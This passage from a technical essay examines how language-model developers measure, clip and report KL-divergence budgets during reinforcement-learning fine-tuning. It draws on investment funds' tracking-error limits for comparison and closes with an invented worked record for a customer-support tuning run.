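The correct version also produced better models, as measured on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology questions. When responses came from an earlier copy of the policy, as in asynchronous training, none of the four versions had a correct gradient, but a KL penalty could still stabilize training.

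A published β means little unless the developers also state which KL estimator they used and where they applied it. Two teams that both report β = 0.1 might apply quite different penalties, and one might apply none.

### What clipping hides

Some training code also clips log-ratios, so a log-ratio of 12 might count as 4. This keeps a few extreme responses from dominating an update. Tang and colleagues, whose 2026 analysis of reward error appeared in an earlier section, show that clipping reduces noise but adds bias. Larger samples also reduce noise, but they don't remove the bias, because clipping changes the objective.

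They recommend a threshold that clips this fraction of responses:

2 · (√(ln(4/δ) / (2n)) + √(ln(4/δ) / (2nk)))

Here n is the number of prompts, k is the number of responses to each, and δ is the accepted chance that the error bound fails. With four responses to each prompt and δ at 5%, the rule clips the most extreme 14% of responses for 1,000 prompts and 1.4% for 100,000 prompts. The rule comes from a worst-case bound that probably overstates the noise, so it may clip more than necessary.

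For a policy 2 nats from its reference with normally distributed rewards, clipping the log-ratios of 14% of responses lowers the measured KL to 1.86 nats. That error is small, but clipping most affects the responses that matter most for a safety check. Suppose 1% of the tuned policy's responses show a behaviour that appears in one in a million of the reference's responses. This should add about 0.09 nats to the average, but clipping at the same threshold reduces that to 0.04. Developers who clip during training should still report the unclipped KL.

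The analysis also helps with planning the measurement. If every response takes the same amount of compute, sampling one response to each of as many prompts as possible gives the tightest error bound. Sampling several responses per prompt makes sense when prompts are long and take a lot of compute to process. If processing a prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, the rule suggests four responses per prompt.

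### Which prompts use the budget

Even a perfect measurement applies only to the prompts in the sample. The next table describes an invented model that answers three types of prompt.

| Prompt type | KL per response (nats) | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation | 0.5 | 80% | 65% |
| Coding | 1.0 | 15% | 15% |
| Medical questions | 9.0 | 5% | 20% |
| Average KL | | 1.0 | 2.3 |

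The average KL divergence from the reference more than doubles in deployment, although the model hasn't changed, because people ask more medical questions than the training set contained. The training average also hides how far the policy has moved on those questions. Nine nats is enough to turn an answer that the reference gives once in 8,000 tries into the only one the policy gives.

Tang and colleagues separate these two problems. Their bound on reward error contains one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy. The first factor is 1.2 in the example, but it becomes infinite if people ask a type of question that never appeared in the reward model's training data. The second factor depends on the worst prompt and equals exp(KL) when rewards are normally distributed. For the policy in the table, it is about 8,100 even though the average KL in training is only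 1 nat, so the average can be the wrong figure to monitor.

Funds deal with concentration by splitting their results into sources. Norges Bank divides the fund into 292 mandates, each with its own benchmark, and these benchmarks add up to the ministry's. This lets it trace the whole excess return of 0.30 percentage points a year to its sources. Managing broad portfolios close to the index contributed 0.17 points, choosing individual securities 0.10, and allocation between markets and asset types 0.03. Property alone lost 0.13 points. CalPERS's policy requires a report at least twice a year that splits performance or risk into sources.

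Tracking error is harder to split than return, because positions partly offset one another. Three independent strategies with tracking errors of 30, 20 and 20 basis points combine to 41, not 70. KL has no such offsets, so the average KL is the sum of each prompt type's KL times its share of prompts. In the example, medical questions make up 5% of the training prompts and account for 45% of the KL.

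Developers can also split KL by behaviour, labelling each response as, for example, a refusal or an answer. Total KL is then the divergence between the two policies' label frequencies plus the average divergence within each label. Suppose tuning cuts refusals from 10% to 5% of responses and total KL is 1 nat. The change in the refusal rate accounts for only 0.017 nats, and the rest comes from changes in what the model writes when it answers or refuses. This decomposition is standard, but applying it to a KL budget is original here. It would help developers see whether the changes using up the budget are ones they wanted.

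### What developers publish

The recipes Lambert describes include little of this information. Some, such as GLM-5 and TMax, have no KL penalty, and the brief reasons given are speed or a trade-off between reward and stability. Open-instruct keeps a fixed β but applies it in the loss. In 2025, Tang and Munos listed the project among those that might have the gradient problem.

The most informative disclosure is a set of public logs for a reinforcement-learning run on OLMo 2 7B, an open model. The KL penalty coefficient, β, was zero, but the developers recorded KL over about a million responses, and it rose and then fluctuated. Lambert explains that practitioners watch this curve because a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. They do not state a limit for it.

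Research papers more often report the KL that a policy reached, as in the DRRO experiments. Çağatan and Akgün plot KL throughout training. But these figures describe experiments and don't establish how far a released model should be allowed to move.

| | Norwegian fund | CalPERS | Recipes described by Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 125 basis points | 400 basis points | No KL limit given |
| Amount in use | 41 | About 230 | KL curve for one OLMo run |
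| Expected range | None given; five-year average of 43 | 250–350 | None given |
| Reason | Room to keep positions when markets are volatile | Earlier limits, current use and risk tolerance | Speed, or reward against stability |
| Outside scrutiny | Ministry review every four years | Consultants oversee the risk model | Public logs for the OLMo run |

The gap exists partly because the funds answer to someone else. Norges Bank wrote its 2025 letter because the ministry had asked whether the limit was still appropriate, and CalPERS staff needed the board's approval. A developer with no such client doesn't have to explain the choice of β to anyone.

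The main difference, however, is that developers rarely see true reward. Fund managers such as Norges Bank can use market prices to check how much risk they took and whether it raised their returns, but developers have to pay for careful judgements of a small sample of responses.

A fund's closest equivalent to this problem is valuing unlisted property. Independent valuers appraise it every quarter, and their valuations can lag behind the market. In 2022 the Norwegian fund's listed property had weak returns, while its unlisted property held its value and was not written down heavily until 2023. Developers who rely on old labels can likewise miss a fall in quality until someone judges new responses.

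### A worked record

The record below is for an invented run that tunes a model to answer customers' questions about software. It lists the limit separately from the expected operating range, as the funds do. The last column shows which entries someone could check by repeating a measurement or calculation.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the limit | Prevent over-optimisation of a learned reward and preserve coding and translation skills | Judgement |
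| Reference | The instruction-tuned model from before the run, with no resets | Judgement |
| Measure | Average KL per response in nats, using unclipped K1 on 4,000 new prompts with one response each | Measurement, with a standard error of about 0.02 |
| Reliability | 0.5, from 1,000 new responses that experts rated and compared within prompts | Measurement |
| Where true reward peaks | 4.5 nats, from pilot runs, ignoring the loss of other skills | Measurement and a fitted curve |
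| Cost of distance | 0.5 points of true reward per nat | Measured loss of skills, valued by judgement |
| Best KL | 0.46 nats | Calculation |
| Starting β | 1.5, with K1 in the reward | Calculation |
| Operating range | 0.3 to 0.6 nats | Judgement |
| Limit | 0.8 nats | Judgement |
| Tail checks | 30,000 responses to prompts designed to provoke harm, and no prompt type above 2 nats | Measurement against a chosen threshold |
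| Review | KL above 0.8 nats, coding accuracy down by more than 4 percentage points, or a new reward model or reference | Judgement |

The best KL comes from the earlier rule for a correlation that falls as the policy moves, with the standard deviation of true reward set to 1. Under the same assumptions, the operating range keeps at least 96% of the best net gain, and a policy at the limit keeps 90%. The team could have defended a limit of 0.7 or 1.0 in the same way, as long as a reader could see how much net gain each would give up.

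The record should also include what happens if its inputs are wrong. If reliability is 0.3 instead of 0.5, a policy at the limit still gets two thirds of the best net gain possible at that reliability. But if distance from the reference does twice as much harm as the pilot runs suggested, the best KL is only 0.16 nats, and a policy at the limit is worse than the reference. The team should therefore retest coding and translation more often than it re-estimates reliability.

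The record needs separate tail checks because, at 0.8 nats, a behaviour the reference shows once in a million responses could in principle rise to 7.8% of responses. If the 30,000 test responses contain no example of it, the team can be 95% confident that its rate is below one in 10,000 on prompts like those tested, but not on other kinds of prompts.

Suppose the finished model's KL divergence from the reference is 0.5 nats on the test prompts and 0.9 on a sample of customers' prompts three months after release. The model hasn't changed, but its divergence now exceeds the limit, so the team splits the figure by prompt type to find the cause. Most of the increase comes from questions about billing, which were rare in training. As at CalPERS, exceeding the limit leads to a discussion of the options. The team could retrain the model on billing questions with a higher β, or have experts judge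 new answers to see whether a larger budget is justified there. Until it decides, it can send billing questions to the reference model.
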